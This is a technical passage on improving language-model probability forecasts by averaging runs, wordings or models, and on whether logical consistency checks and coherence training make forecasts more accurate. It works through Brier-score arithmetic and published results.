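Averaging does not correct an error that most of the samples share. Murphy (2026) gives an example in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. His program searches the web in steps and keeps a written summary of the evidence, with a probability that it revises after each step. He ran it five times on whether WorldAtlas, a reference website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The reasoning in one run included the point that the site used fixed map images,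 which might take years to update, and that run ended at 0.28. The other four runs left this out and averaged about 0.64. The mean of all five was 0.57, and the site did not make the change in time. More runs would only have brought the mean closer to the model's long-run average, and most of them might have left out the same point.

The spread between runs also differs from uncertainty about the event. If a model writes 0.50 in every run, there is no spread, but the estimate still expresses maximum uncertainty about whether the event will happen. If it writes 0.30 in half its runs and 0.70 in the rest, the average is the same, but the spread shows how much the number depends on the chain of thought. We can check whether events given 50% happen half the time only once we know the outcomes.

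### What averaging does to the Brier score

Averaging does guarantee one improvement in accuracy, however poor the model is. Let F₁ to F_K be the stated probabilities from K runs, M their mean, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Each error can be split into two parts:

Fₖ − y = (Fₖ − M) + (M − y)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus the cross term 2(Fₖ − M)(M − y). Over all the runs, the cross terms add up to zero, because the differences from a mean always do. What remains is

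(1/K) Σ (Fₖ − y)² = (M − y)² + (1/K) Σ (Fₖ − M)²

In words, the mean Brier score of the single runs equals the Brier score of their mean plus the variance of the runs. (This variance divides by K, not by K − 1 as the estimate of run noise does.)

Suppose five runs give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.11 on average. The mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09, which is better by 0.02, the variance of the runs. If the event does not happen, the single runs score 0.51 on average and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The gain is 0.02 either way, so we can calculate it before we know the outcome.

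The mean scores better than the average run, but not better than every run. When the event happened, the run that gave 0.9 scored only 0.01. But nobody could have known in advance to choose that run, and it would have scored worst of the five if the event had not happened.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) justifies averaging with a similar inequality, using the example of a forecaster that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average Brier score is 0.5, while always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. But the paper's inequality averages the outcome as well as the forecasts, which exaggerates the benefit because averaging forecasts cannot remove the uncertainty of the event itself.

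### How many runs are enough

If the run noise is σ, the mean of K runs has an expected Brier score of σ²/K above that of the model's long-run average forecast. A single run is σ² above it. Averaging K runs therefore gains

σ² × (1 − 1/K)

Averaging five runs achieves 80% of the possible gain, ten runs 90% and fifteen runs 93%. The whole possible gain is 0.0064 if the run noise is 0.08. It is 0.0016 if the run noise is 0.04, the value Cao and colleagues measured for AuditForecast.

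Alur and colleagues observed this pattern with their AIA Forecaster, which has several agents search the news independently and then combines their forecasts. They collected 50 forecasts on each of 1,610 prediction-market questions and drew groups of different sizes from them. The Brier score fell sharply between one forecast and five, then only modestly between five and fifteen, and they settled on ten forecasts.

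Averaging also makes the forecast more repeatable. If s is the run noise, the mean of K runs has a standard error of s/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For the bond-buying software, suppose the long-run average probability of a rate cut is 0.62 and the run noise is 0.04. A single run falls below the threshold of 0.6 about 30% of the time. The mean of five runs falls below it about 13% of the time, and the mean of ten about 6%.

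Averaging does not correct an error that all the runs share. If every run overstates the probability of a cut by 0.10, so does the mean of a thousand runs. That error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, more than averaging could subtract when the run noise is 0.08. Averaging also helps little when a model gives nearly the same answers every time, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment.

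### Which average to use

Suppose four runs give 0.55, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66, while a fifth gives 0.05. The results are:

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.496 |
| Median | 0.600 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest) | 0.590 |
| Log-odds average | 0.441 |

If the 0.05 came from a misread question, the median is the safest choice. But if that run found an important fact the others missed, as in the WorldAtlas case, the median discards it. Without such outliers, the mean makes better use of the runs. When the noise is bell-shaped and there are many runs, the median needs about 50% more runs to be as steady as the mean.

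The log-odds average converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, takes the mean and converts back. It gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, which is why 0.05 lowers it so much. When all the forecasts are on the same side of 0.5, the log-odds average is farther from 0.5 than the ordinary mean. For 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the ordinary mean is 0.947 and the log-odds average is 0.963.

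The log-odds average has its own guarantee, for a different measure of accuracy. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let G₁ be the geometric mean of the stated probabilities and G₀ that of 1 minus each of them. The log loss of the log-odds average is lower than the average log loss of the single runs by

−log(G₁ + G₀)

The accuracy gained by averaging equals Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage score for K wordings, divided by K. The more money a trader could make from the disagreement between estimates, the more accuracy the forecaster gains by averaging them. For the five runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.056 whether or not the event happens.

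Taking medians can make probabilities inconsistent even when each run is consistent. Suppose each run gives probabilities that a rate will be cut, left unchanged or raised, and three runs give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Each run totals 1, but the medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which total only 0.7. The means always total 1 if each run does.

The choice of averaging method has made little difference in published tests. Alur and colleagues used ten forecasts per question on a set from ForecastBench and obtained Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with a trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. Murphy found that averaging log-odds was slightly better than the mean. He also tried pulling the result towards 0.5 when the runs disagreed, but the forecasts were best without this adjustment.

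Asking another model to combine the forecasts can be less accurate than averaging them. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten forecasts and produce its own, the Brier score was 0.1168, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Having it choose the best of the ten gave 0.1191. The score improved to 0.1125 when the model could search for facts to settle the disagreements and its forecast replaced the mean only if it reported high confidence. Murphy found a similar method worse than the mean in early tests, so the advantage may depend on the system.

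Alur and colleagues improved their forecasts more by correcting a shared error than by averaging ten forecasts. They found that language models stay too close to 0.5, so they multiplied the log-odds of the mean forecast by √3, a factor taken from earlier research. This turns 0.62 into 0.70. The correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports an improvement of 0.016 on yes/no questions from fitting a similar correction to tournament bots' forecasts. But Murphy found no clear benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a correction that helps one model may not help another.

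### How to spend fifteen calls

A forecaster who can afford fifteen calls has to choose between repeating one prompt and rewording it. As in an audit, averaging over K wordings with R runs each leaves a variance of

V_W/K + V_R/(KR)

With the values used earlier, a run noise of 0.08 and a wording effect of 0.05, the typical error is:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
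| 1 | 15 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.024 |

The errors here are distances from the average the model would give over all possible wordings and runs, which may itself be far from the truth. Running three wordings once each gives an error of 0.054, as small as running one wording fifteen times, and uses a fifth of the calls.

An audit needs repeated runs of each wording to separate the variation between runs from the variation between wordings. A forecaster only wants both to average out, so the best use of the fifteen calls is to give each one a different wording. The order of the evidence can also vary, since Dixon found that it affects the estimates.

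Every wording must still describe the same event. If one of fifteen wordings is faulty and produces an estimate that is 0.30 too high, the average rises by 0.02. Repeating one prompt may also be cheaper than using several wordings, because some services return several independent replies to a single request. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes drawing eight scores in one call from a model that grades other models' answers.

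### How much accuracy averaging has gained

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using five scoring rules as the reward, and sampled five forecasts for each of 965 new questions. For the model trained on the Brier score, one run scored 0.1655 and the median of five scored 0.1610, an improvement of 0.0045. The average score of all five runs, 0.1648, is a fairer baseline than one run, and the median improved on it by 0.0038.

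The baseline matters more for the model trained on another rule, the spherical score. Its five runs averaged 0.1680 and the median scored 0.1648, a real gain of 0.0032. Compared with its single run, which happened to score 0.1654, the median looks like almost no improvement.

We can use the Brier identity to compare the published results. Dividing the gain by 1 − 1/K gives the variance of the runs, and the square root of that variance is the run noise that would explain the gain. The last column shows this noise, which is only approximate for the medians because the identity does not strictly apply to them.

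| Forecaster | Method | Single run | Combined | Implied run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Mean of 10 | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.1, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* | Mean of 10 | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 0.11 |
| Turtel and colleagues, trained on Brier score | Median of 5 | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.07 |
| Turtel and colleagues, before training | Median of 5 | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.10 |

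The gains are small, between 0.004 and 0.010, and are about what ordinary noise between runs would produce. The single-run figure for the AIA Forecaster is uncertain, because in another comparison on the same questions the forecasts without averaging scored 0.1199, which would imply noise of 0.08 between runs. *CHAIN* (2026), which proposes a different forecasting method, reports a similar gain for DeepSeek-V3, from 0.2347 to 0.2307 with five forecasts, and treats it as evidence that averaging alone achieves little.

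Training lowered the Brier score of GPT-OSS-120B by up to 0.021, nearly three times as much as the median of five did for the untrained model. After training, the median lowered the models' scores by only 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.007 before.

Calibration did not improve along with the Brier score. In all five trained models, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was slightly larger for the medians than for the single runs, by 0.0003 to 0.0056. Differences that small could be chance, but there is also a reason to expect them. Averaging makes forecasts less extreme, so if the single runs are well calibrated, their average will tend to be too cautious.

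Changing the forecaster can also reduce noise. When Murphy's program kept its written summary of the evidence, the standard deviation between runs on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The forecasts, each an average of five runs, also became much more accurate, with their Brier score (converted from the index Murphy reports) falling from about 0.045 to 0.025.

The lower noise probably explains little of that improvement. In an average of five runs, it would reduce the Brier score by about (0.094² − 0.030²)/5 = 0.0016, less than a tenth of the total fall, so the summary must also have changed the average forecast. With GPT-5.4, the spread between runs rose slightly when the summary was used, and the forecasts were no more accurate.

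### When the forecasts are too alike

A forecaster can also spread the calls over different models. The same identity applies, so the gain is again the variance of the forecasts. Different models may also have different biases, which can partly cancel. If n models have errors with standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ = 0.10 and seven models, the typical error of the mean is 0.063 if ρ is 0.3 and 0.091 if ρ is 0.8. In the second case, adding more models cannot reduce the error below 0.089.

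For *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues collected forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each forecast gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The Brier score used here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Averaging all seven models' forecasts improved this score by only 0.0047 compared with the models' mean individual score. The averaged forecast's score was not statistically significantly different from any single model's.

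Good forecasts of the same matches should resemble one another, since they all favour the stronger team, so the high correlation does not by itself show that the models made the same errors. The small gain from averaging is more informative. By the Brier identity, it equals the variance between the models summed over the three outcomes, so the models typically differed by only about 0.04 on each outcome. AuditForecast's runs differed from one another by at least as much, although they forecast a different kind of event.

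The average forecast also may not beat the best model. The seven models' scores ranged from 0.506 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best, to 0.546 for Mistral Large, the worst, with a mean of about 0.524. Improving on that mean by 0.0047 would still leave the average forecast behind Gemini. But nobody knew before the tournament which model would come first, and the differences between models were not statistically significant either.

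*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) had raised hopes for this approach. It combined the forecasts of twelve models, on the idea that models with different training would make different mistakes, and compared them with human forecasts from a tournament. But Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models now make highly correlated predictions on Metaculus questions. With a fixed number of samples, the best combinations used models that were accurate but different from each other. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

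Averaging a good model's estimates with a weaker model's can reduce error more than averaging them with an equally good model's, if the weaker model's errors are less correlated with the good model's. Suppose the good model's errors have a variance of 0.010. Averaging with an equally good model whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 with its own lowers the variance only to 0.00975. Averaging with a worse model, whose errors have a variance of 0.016 but are uncorrelated with its own, lowers it to 0.0065. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, draws the same conclusion from published results. However, in *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), choosing the most dissimilar models did not consistently improve predictions, and choosing one representative from each group of similar models worked better.

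### What tournament entrants do

Most successful entrants in forecasting tournaments for bots combine several forecasts. The *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, run by Metaculus, drew replies from 39 developers of bots in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winners combined forecasts, which would be 25 of the 29. These figures don't show that combining forecasts is why they won, because only ten developers without prizes replied, and many of them may have averaged their forecasts too.

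## Making forecasts consistent, and whether that makes them accurate

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes all three tests. It gives the same answer in every run and under every wording, and its probabilities for a rate cut and no cut add up to 1. But its forecasts are useless to the bond-buying company, and its Brier score is always 0.25.

Estimates can therefore be consistent and still inaccurate, but inconsistency proves that some of them are wrong. The true probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, so if a model's answers total 1 + G, at least one of them is off by |G|/2 or more. The remaining practical questions are whether more consistent models tend to be better forecasters and whether making a model more consistent makes it more accurate.

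### Do more consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's arbitrage score with its Brier score. They left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including them would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger than it is. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. F(B given A) is the stated probability of B if A happens.

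| Check | Requirement | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Does a constant 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A′) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | F(A and B) is at most F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | F(A or B) is at least F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
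| And with or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not-B) × (1 − F(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not-A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

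On questions from forecasting sites, the conditional check has the strongest link to accuracy. If a model gives 0.62 for a rate cut in December, and 0.50 for a cut at the following meeting if there is one in December, it should give 0.31 for cuts at both. A model that answers 0.5 to every question fails this check, because it should give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for cuts at both.

That may be why the check is informative. The three checks that a constant forecast of 0.5 fails have an average correlation with accuracy of 0.63 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.70 on the news questions. For the seven checks that it passes, the averages are 0.41 and 0.03. A model that stays close to 0.5 can do well on those seven checks with little knowledge of the world, which would weaken their correlation with accuracy.

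The evidence is thin, though, because Paleka and colleagues had at most 15 forecasters, some of them the same model with and without reasoning. With so few, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 or below about −0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The −0.36 for negation isn't significant, so it doesn't prove that models with smaller negation gaps forecast worse, but it does mean that the 0.60 from the other set of questions may not hold elsewhere.

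Andrews and Sarkar found a much closer link. They ranked 15 models by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from their forecasts of share returns, and again by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit but only 32 in Brier score, which ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

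Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because both scores come from the same answers and contradictory answers can't all be right. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, a guarantee about nearest consistent forecasts (explained below) implies that the contradictions alone added at least 0.003 to the Brier score. Memorization may also contribute, because several of the models finished training after the dates they had to forecast, and a model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and coherent. The task is also unusual because a model that can use the bell curve well could do well on both scores.

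Caspar Oesterheld looked for the same link in a field where no outcome settles the questions, in a preliminary experiment that a colleague cross-posted to the forum LessWrong. Models rated critiques on philosophical and similar questions, and Oesterheld compared each model's error rate in ranking the critiques with how much its average rating changed when a critique was slightly reworded. There were 398 reworded critiques, and each model rated each version 20 to 40 times. As in the rewording test described earlier, Oesterheld subtracted the part of the difference that random variation between runs would explain.

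A model that gave every critique the same rating would have looked perfectly consistent, like the forecaster that always answers 0.5. Oesterheld therefore divided the squared difference between versions by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole data set. This correction would also work for forecasts, although it rewards a model for using extreme ratings.

Across 32 models, inconsistency and ranking error had a correlation of 0.38, excluding one extremely inconsistent model. With that model included, the correlation was 0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

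### Capability as a common cause

A more capable model is likely to handle the word "not" better and to know more about central banks. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with consistency and 0.8 with accuracy, and nothing else connects the two. Consistency and accuracy will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, about as high as the combined figure for the forecasting sites. In that case, making one of these models more consistent would not change its accuracy.

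Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that capability explains part of their result. They also correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier. The correlations were 0.55 on the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions, a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten consistency checks combined. With their frequentist score, the combined checks correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency may therefore carry some information that an exam score does not, but MMLU is only a rough measure of capability, and a better one might correlate with the Brier scores just as strongly.

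Holding the model fixed is more informative, because differences between models then can't explain the result. Oesterheld tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of instructions, examples and temperature. The combinations that made it more consistent also tended to make it a better judge, with a correlation of 0.24 that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). But consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variance in ranking error. The same experiment with the older Claude Haiku 3 gave a correlation of 0.03, though its developer retired the model before Oesterheld could finish.

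The remaining way to test whether consistency improves accuracy is to make a forecaster more consistent and measure its accuracy again. Researchers have tried several methods, from asking one extra question to training a second model.

### Asking both ways

The cheapest repair uses the two answers a tester already has. If p is the stated probability of a cut and q that of no cut, then 1 − q is a second estimate of the probability of a cut, and we can take the midpoint:

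m = (p + 1 − q) / 2

This cancels any equal tendency to endorse both statements. Suppose the model's underlying probability is θ and it adds b to the probability of whatever statement it is asked about. Then p = θ + b and q = 1 − θ + b, so

m = (θ + b + 1 − 1 + θ − b) / 2 = θ

If a model gives 0.62 for a cut and 0.48 for no cut, the second answer implies 0.52 for a cut, and the midpoint of 0.62 and 0.52 is 0.57. If the run noise is the same for both questions, the midpoint has half the noise variance of a single answer.

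Taking the midpoint between the model's answer and one minus its answer to the negated question leaves other errors in place. If the model favours one outcome under both questions, for example by overstating the probability of a cut by 0.10 and understating that of no cut by 0.10, the two answers already add up to 1 and the midpoint changes nothing. The midpoint can even be less accurate than the original answer. Suppose the model correctly gives 0.90 for an event but ignores "not" in a fifth of runs, so its answers for the complement average 0.26 instead of 0.10. The midpoint is then 0.82, which is further from the correct probability than the original 0.90.

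If we treat p and 1 − q as two forecasts of the same event, the Brier identity for averages shows that their midpoint's Brier score is better than the average of their two scores by exactly G²/4, whatever the outcome. For a gap (G) of 0.10, that is 0.0025. The midpoint can still score worse than p alone. If the bank cuts, p = 0.62 scores 0.144, while the midpoint, 0.57, scores 0.185.

This distinction matters for real forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, GPT-5.1's single-run forecasts scored 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their complements, and the mean squared gap was 0.0468. The midpoint would therefore have scored about

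(0.1517 + 0.1765) / 2 − 0.0468 / 4 = 0.1524

The midpoints score no better than the original forecast, even though they remove the negation gap completely. The complement was too inaccurate to help at equal weight. Giving it a weight of about a quarter would have lowered the score to 0.149, but choosing that weight would have required knowing some outcomes. Repeating the original question would have been a better use of the second call. Judging by the study's ten-run average, the mean of two runs would have scored about 0.146.

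### Asking both questions in one prompt

We can put both questions in the same prompt instead of combining two answers afterwards. The numbers then usually add up to 1, as Andrews and Sarkar found when they asked about an event and its complement together. A model that has just written 0.62 for a cut only has to subtract to get 0.38 for no cut.

When a single prompt asks for both probabilities, the second number adds no information, and the pair no longer tests the model. The model may still tend to endorse whichever statement it is asked about first. Suppose it gives 0.62 for a cut and 0.38 for no cut when the prompt asks about the cut first, but 0.48 for no cut and 0.52 for a cut when the order is reversed. Each reply is coherent, but the two probabilities of a cut differ by 0.10, the same as the gap between separate sessions. Averaging them gives 0.57, the same midpoint as before, and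 still takes two prompts.

A joint prompt is still useful when someone needs a whole set of probabilities at once, such as those of a rate being cut, left unchanged or raised.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Calculating Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage score also produces a set of consistent prices, the prices a trader would move the market to. Their program ArbitrageForecaster uses these prices to make forecasts. It has a model write one or more questions with a known logical relation to the original, such as its negation, and gets a forecast for each question, including the original, from an ordinary forecaster. It then calculates the consistent prices and returns the one for the original question. If the ordinary forecaster gives 0.62 for a question and 0.48 for its negation, ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.571.

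ArbitrageForecaster's answers aren't guaranteed to be consistent with each other, because it adjusts each question against a different paraphrase. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. When a user asks the original question, ArbitrageForecaster pairs it with the first paraphrase and returns about 0.55. When a user asks the first paraphrase instead, the program pairs it with the second and returns about 0.65. The two answers still differ by about 0.1, as they did before the adjustment.

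Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the program to its own output, up to four times. If the program uses only negation, each level doubles the number of calls, so four levels take 2⁴ = 16. If it uses both negation and paraphrase, each level triples the number, so four levels take 3⁴ = 81.

In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the program became more consistent with each level on the checks it used. The improvement was largest for negation, where the relation works the same in both directions, and smallest for the expected-evidence check. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both, but did not reliably improve consistency on the checks the program had not used, or the Brier score.

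This is more direct evidence than the correlations between models, because the same model became more consistent without its forecasts becoming noticeably better. The experiments were preliminary and covered one small model, so they could have missed the kind of modest gain that averaging usually brings.

### Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts

Projection is a more general repair for a set of related questions. It replaces the forecasts with the consistent set that has the smallest sum of squared changes. For an event and its complement, projection subtracts half the excess over 1 from each answer, so 0.62 and 0.48 become 0.57 and 0.43. For three outcomes that total 1.14, it subtracts a third of the excess, about 0.047, from each, as long as no probability would fall below zero.

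Here there is a real guarantee. Let F be the list of stated probabilities, F* its projection and y the list of outcomes, each 1 or 0. Dragonevskiy states the result, which extends earlier work, as

‖F* − y‖² ≤ ‖F − y‖² − ‖F − F*‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences. The total Brier score of the set therefore improves by at least the sum of squared changes, whatever the outcomes. This is because every possible list of outcomes is consistent, and the consistent lists form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving from outside such a region to its nearest point brings you closer to every point in it.

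*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* seems to contradict this with an example in which projection makes a forecast worse. A model gives a candidate a probability of 0.40 of winning by at least 1% and 0.50 of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. But if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it less accurate.

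Both claims are correct. In the bad case, the first forecast's error rises from 0 to 0.05, while the second's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.040 to 0.025, so the set is more accurate overall. The guarantee doesn't extend to each question in the set. This matters because a forecaster often cares about only one question and added the others just to check it.

In the study, projection removed every inconsistency but lowered GPT-5.1's Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%, from 0.1517 to 0.1474. Some of the improvement must have been on the added questions, which that score does not count.

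Dragonevskiy tried a related method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using true or false statements instead of forecasts. Making the answers to a statement and its negation agree raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2%. Making the answers to two versions of the same question agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. The guarantee does not apply to the share of correct answers. Making two answers agree also can't add knowledge that neither contains, and answers that are right about half the time contain little.

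### Reading the reasoning behind each forecast

Projection treats all the forecasts in a set as equally reliable. But a person reconciling forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 would consider how the model arrived at each, since one might rest on recent polls and the other on a general remark about the economy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a method that uses the model's reasoning for each forecast.

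Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each ForecastBench question, forming clusters that averaged about seven questions, including the original. Each cluster contained the original question's complement, a chain of questions in which each event implies the next and, where possible, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. A second model call rejected faulty relations. The researchers checked 50 approved groups of each type by hand and found no errors.

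For each question, GPT-5.1 gave a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. Finally, a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, took the whole cluster as input, including all the probabilities and reasons, and produced a revised forecast for each question. This forecast was Qwen's renormalised token probability of "yes".

The researchers fine-tuned this smaller model, meaning that they trained it further for the task. The training penalty had three parts of almost equal weight:

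- the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known;
- the squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discouraged large revisions;
- the squared violations of the complement and total-of-1 rules, plus a penalty for any chain of events in the wrong order.

Only the first part needs outcomes. The training questions appeared between March 2025 and February 2026, and the test questions between 10 May and 5 July 2026. The test questions appeared after the release of Qwen3.6, so the smaller model could not have seen their outcomes in training. Of the test questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from data series.

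Over three training runs, the average Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, a statistically significant improvement of 9.3%. It fell by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on data questions. The squared negation gap fell by 89%, and forecasts of the complements improved by 20%, which suggests that much of the original disagreement came from errors in those forecasts.

The table compares this with other ways of revising the same forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

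| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in squared negation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, full method | −9.3% | −89% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |
| Fine-tuned model without the reasons | −2.7% | −85% |
| Fine-tuned model without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Fine-tuned model that reads ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −72% |
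| GPT-5.1 reads the clusters, without fine-tuning | −5.8% | −22% |

When fine-tuned without the reasons, the model was almost as consistent but lost most of its gain in accuracy, and did about as well as projection. It improved by only 2.7%, although it had the same training outcomes to learn from. This weakens the objection that the model trained with reasons improved merely by learning how ForecastBench questions tend to turn out.

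When GPT-5.1 received the questions, the probabilities and the rules those probabilities had to obey, it made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. When the prompt included the reasons, it improved the Brier score by 5.8% but removed only about a fifth of the squared negation gap.

The comparisons also show that the extra accuracy did not come from the consistency penalty. Without the penalty, the Brier score was about the same (−9.7%), and the small difference could easily be chance. Related questions were not necessary either. When the model read ten runs of the same question instead, the improvement was 8.9%, again not significantly different. In each of these successful versions, a model read several sets of reasons and had learned from past outcomes how to weigh them. The related questions and the penalty mainly improved consistency.

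The difference in Brier score between the full method and a plain average of ten runs is not statistically significant either (p = 0.21). For a single question, averaging ten runs may therefore do nearly as well as using a trained model. The full method has a clearer advantage for sets of related forecasts. In sets of three or more outcomes, it reduced the squared error of the totals by 90%, compared with 21% for averaging.

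A correction aimed at accuracy can also make forecasts less consistent. The researchers multiplied GPT-5.1's log-odds by √3, the adjustment that had helped Alur and colleagues, and the squared negation gap rose by 61%. In the rate-cut example, the adjustment turns 0.62 into 0.70 and 0.48 into 0.47, so the total rises from 1.10 to 1.17. The adjustment also made GPT-5.1's forecasts 1.7% less accurate.

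### Training a model to be coherent

All these repairs leave the forecaster unchanged. A more ambitious idea is to train it to give coherent answers. Because the consistency tests don't require known outcomes, the training data would be almost unlimited and could include questions about 2040.

Andrews proposes to generate groups of events with known logical relations, ask the model for the probability of each, and penalize it by the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against its answers. Each event should be worded in several ways, so that the model is also penalized for sensitivity to phrasing. A second model could look for groups that the first is likely to fail on. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program scores the whole group exactly, whereas many training methods rely on another model's judgement of each answer. Oesterheld hopes that rewarding consistency could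 improve models' reasoning about philosophy, where people disagree about the answers but can often agree that two questions should have the same answer.

None of them claims that coherence is enough to make forecasts accurate. Andrews describes the penalty as an addition to other training signals, because a coherent model can have arbitrary beliefs. The simplest example is a model that always answers 0.5, which would incur no penalty on negation gaps. Adding conditional questions or sets of three outcomes would penalize that model, but not one that is certain of a single wrong picture of the future.

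Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this is a practical problem. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to judge whether statements were true. In some runs he added a penalty equal to a trader's guaranteed profit from contradictions, either between a statement and its negation or between a Russian and an English version of the question. The typical profit from negation fell from 0.237 before training to 0.003. (A profit of 0.237 corresponds to a negation gap of 0.47.)

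But in two of the four runs with the penalty, the model learned to give probabilities that were consistent but not accurate, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this failure. Either every probability was close to 0.5, or the probabilities were extreme and agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

Training on accuracy alone instead made the model less consistent. Its share of correct answers rose from 55% to 86%, but the profit from negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331. Given the correlations between models, one would not expect a single model to become less consistent as it became more accurate. Training Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions, as described earlier, also widened its negation gaps.

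To fix this, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, so the method now required labels. Over ten new runs, the average profit from negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for training on accuracy alone, and eight of the ten runs were stable by his criteria. The share of correct answers was 84.8% with the extra penalties and 83.2% without, a difference within the variation between runs. The coherence penalty had made the answers agree without visibly reducing accuracy or clearly improving it.

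The Brier penalty accounted for part of the improvement on negation, because it trained the model on the right answer for both a statement and its negation. By itself, it reduced the profit from negation to 0.118. Contradictions between the Russian and English questions fell only when the coherence penalty was present.

A model may also learn to handle the particular negation phrases in its training instead of negation in general. Dragonevskiy tested this with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, by replacing the Russian for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that". The typical profit rose from almost exactly zero to 0.005, about 1/24 of the figure without the coherence penalty, so most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase.

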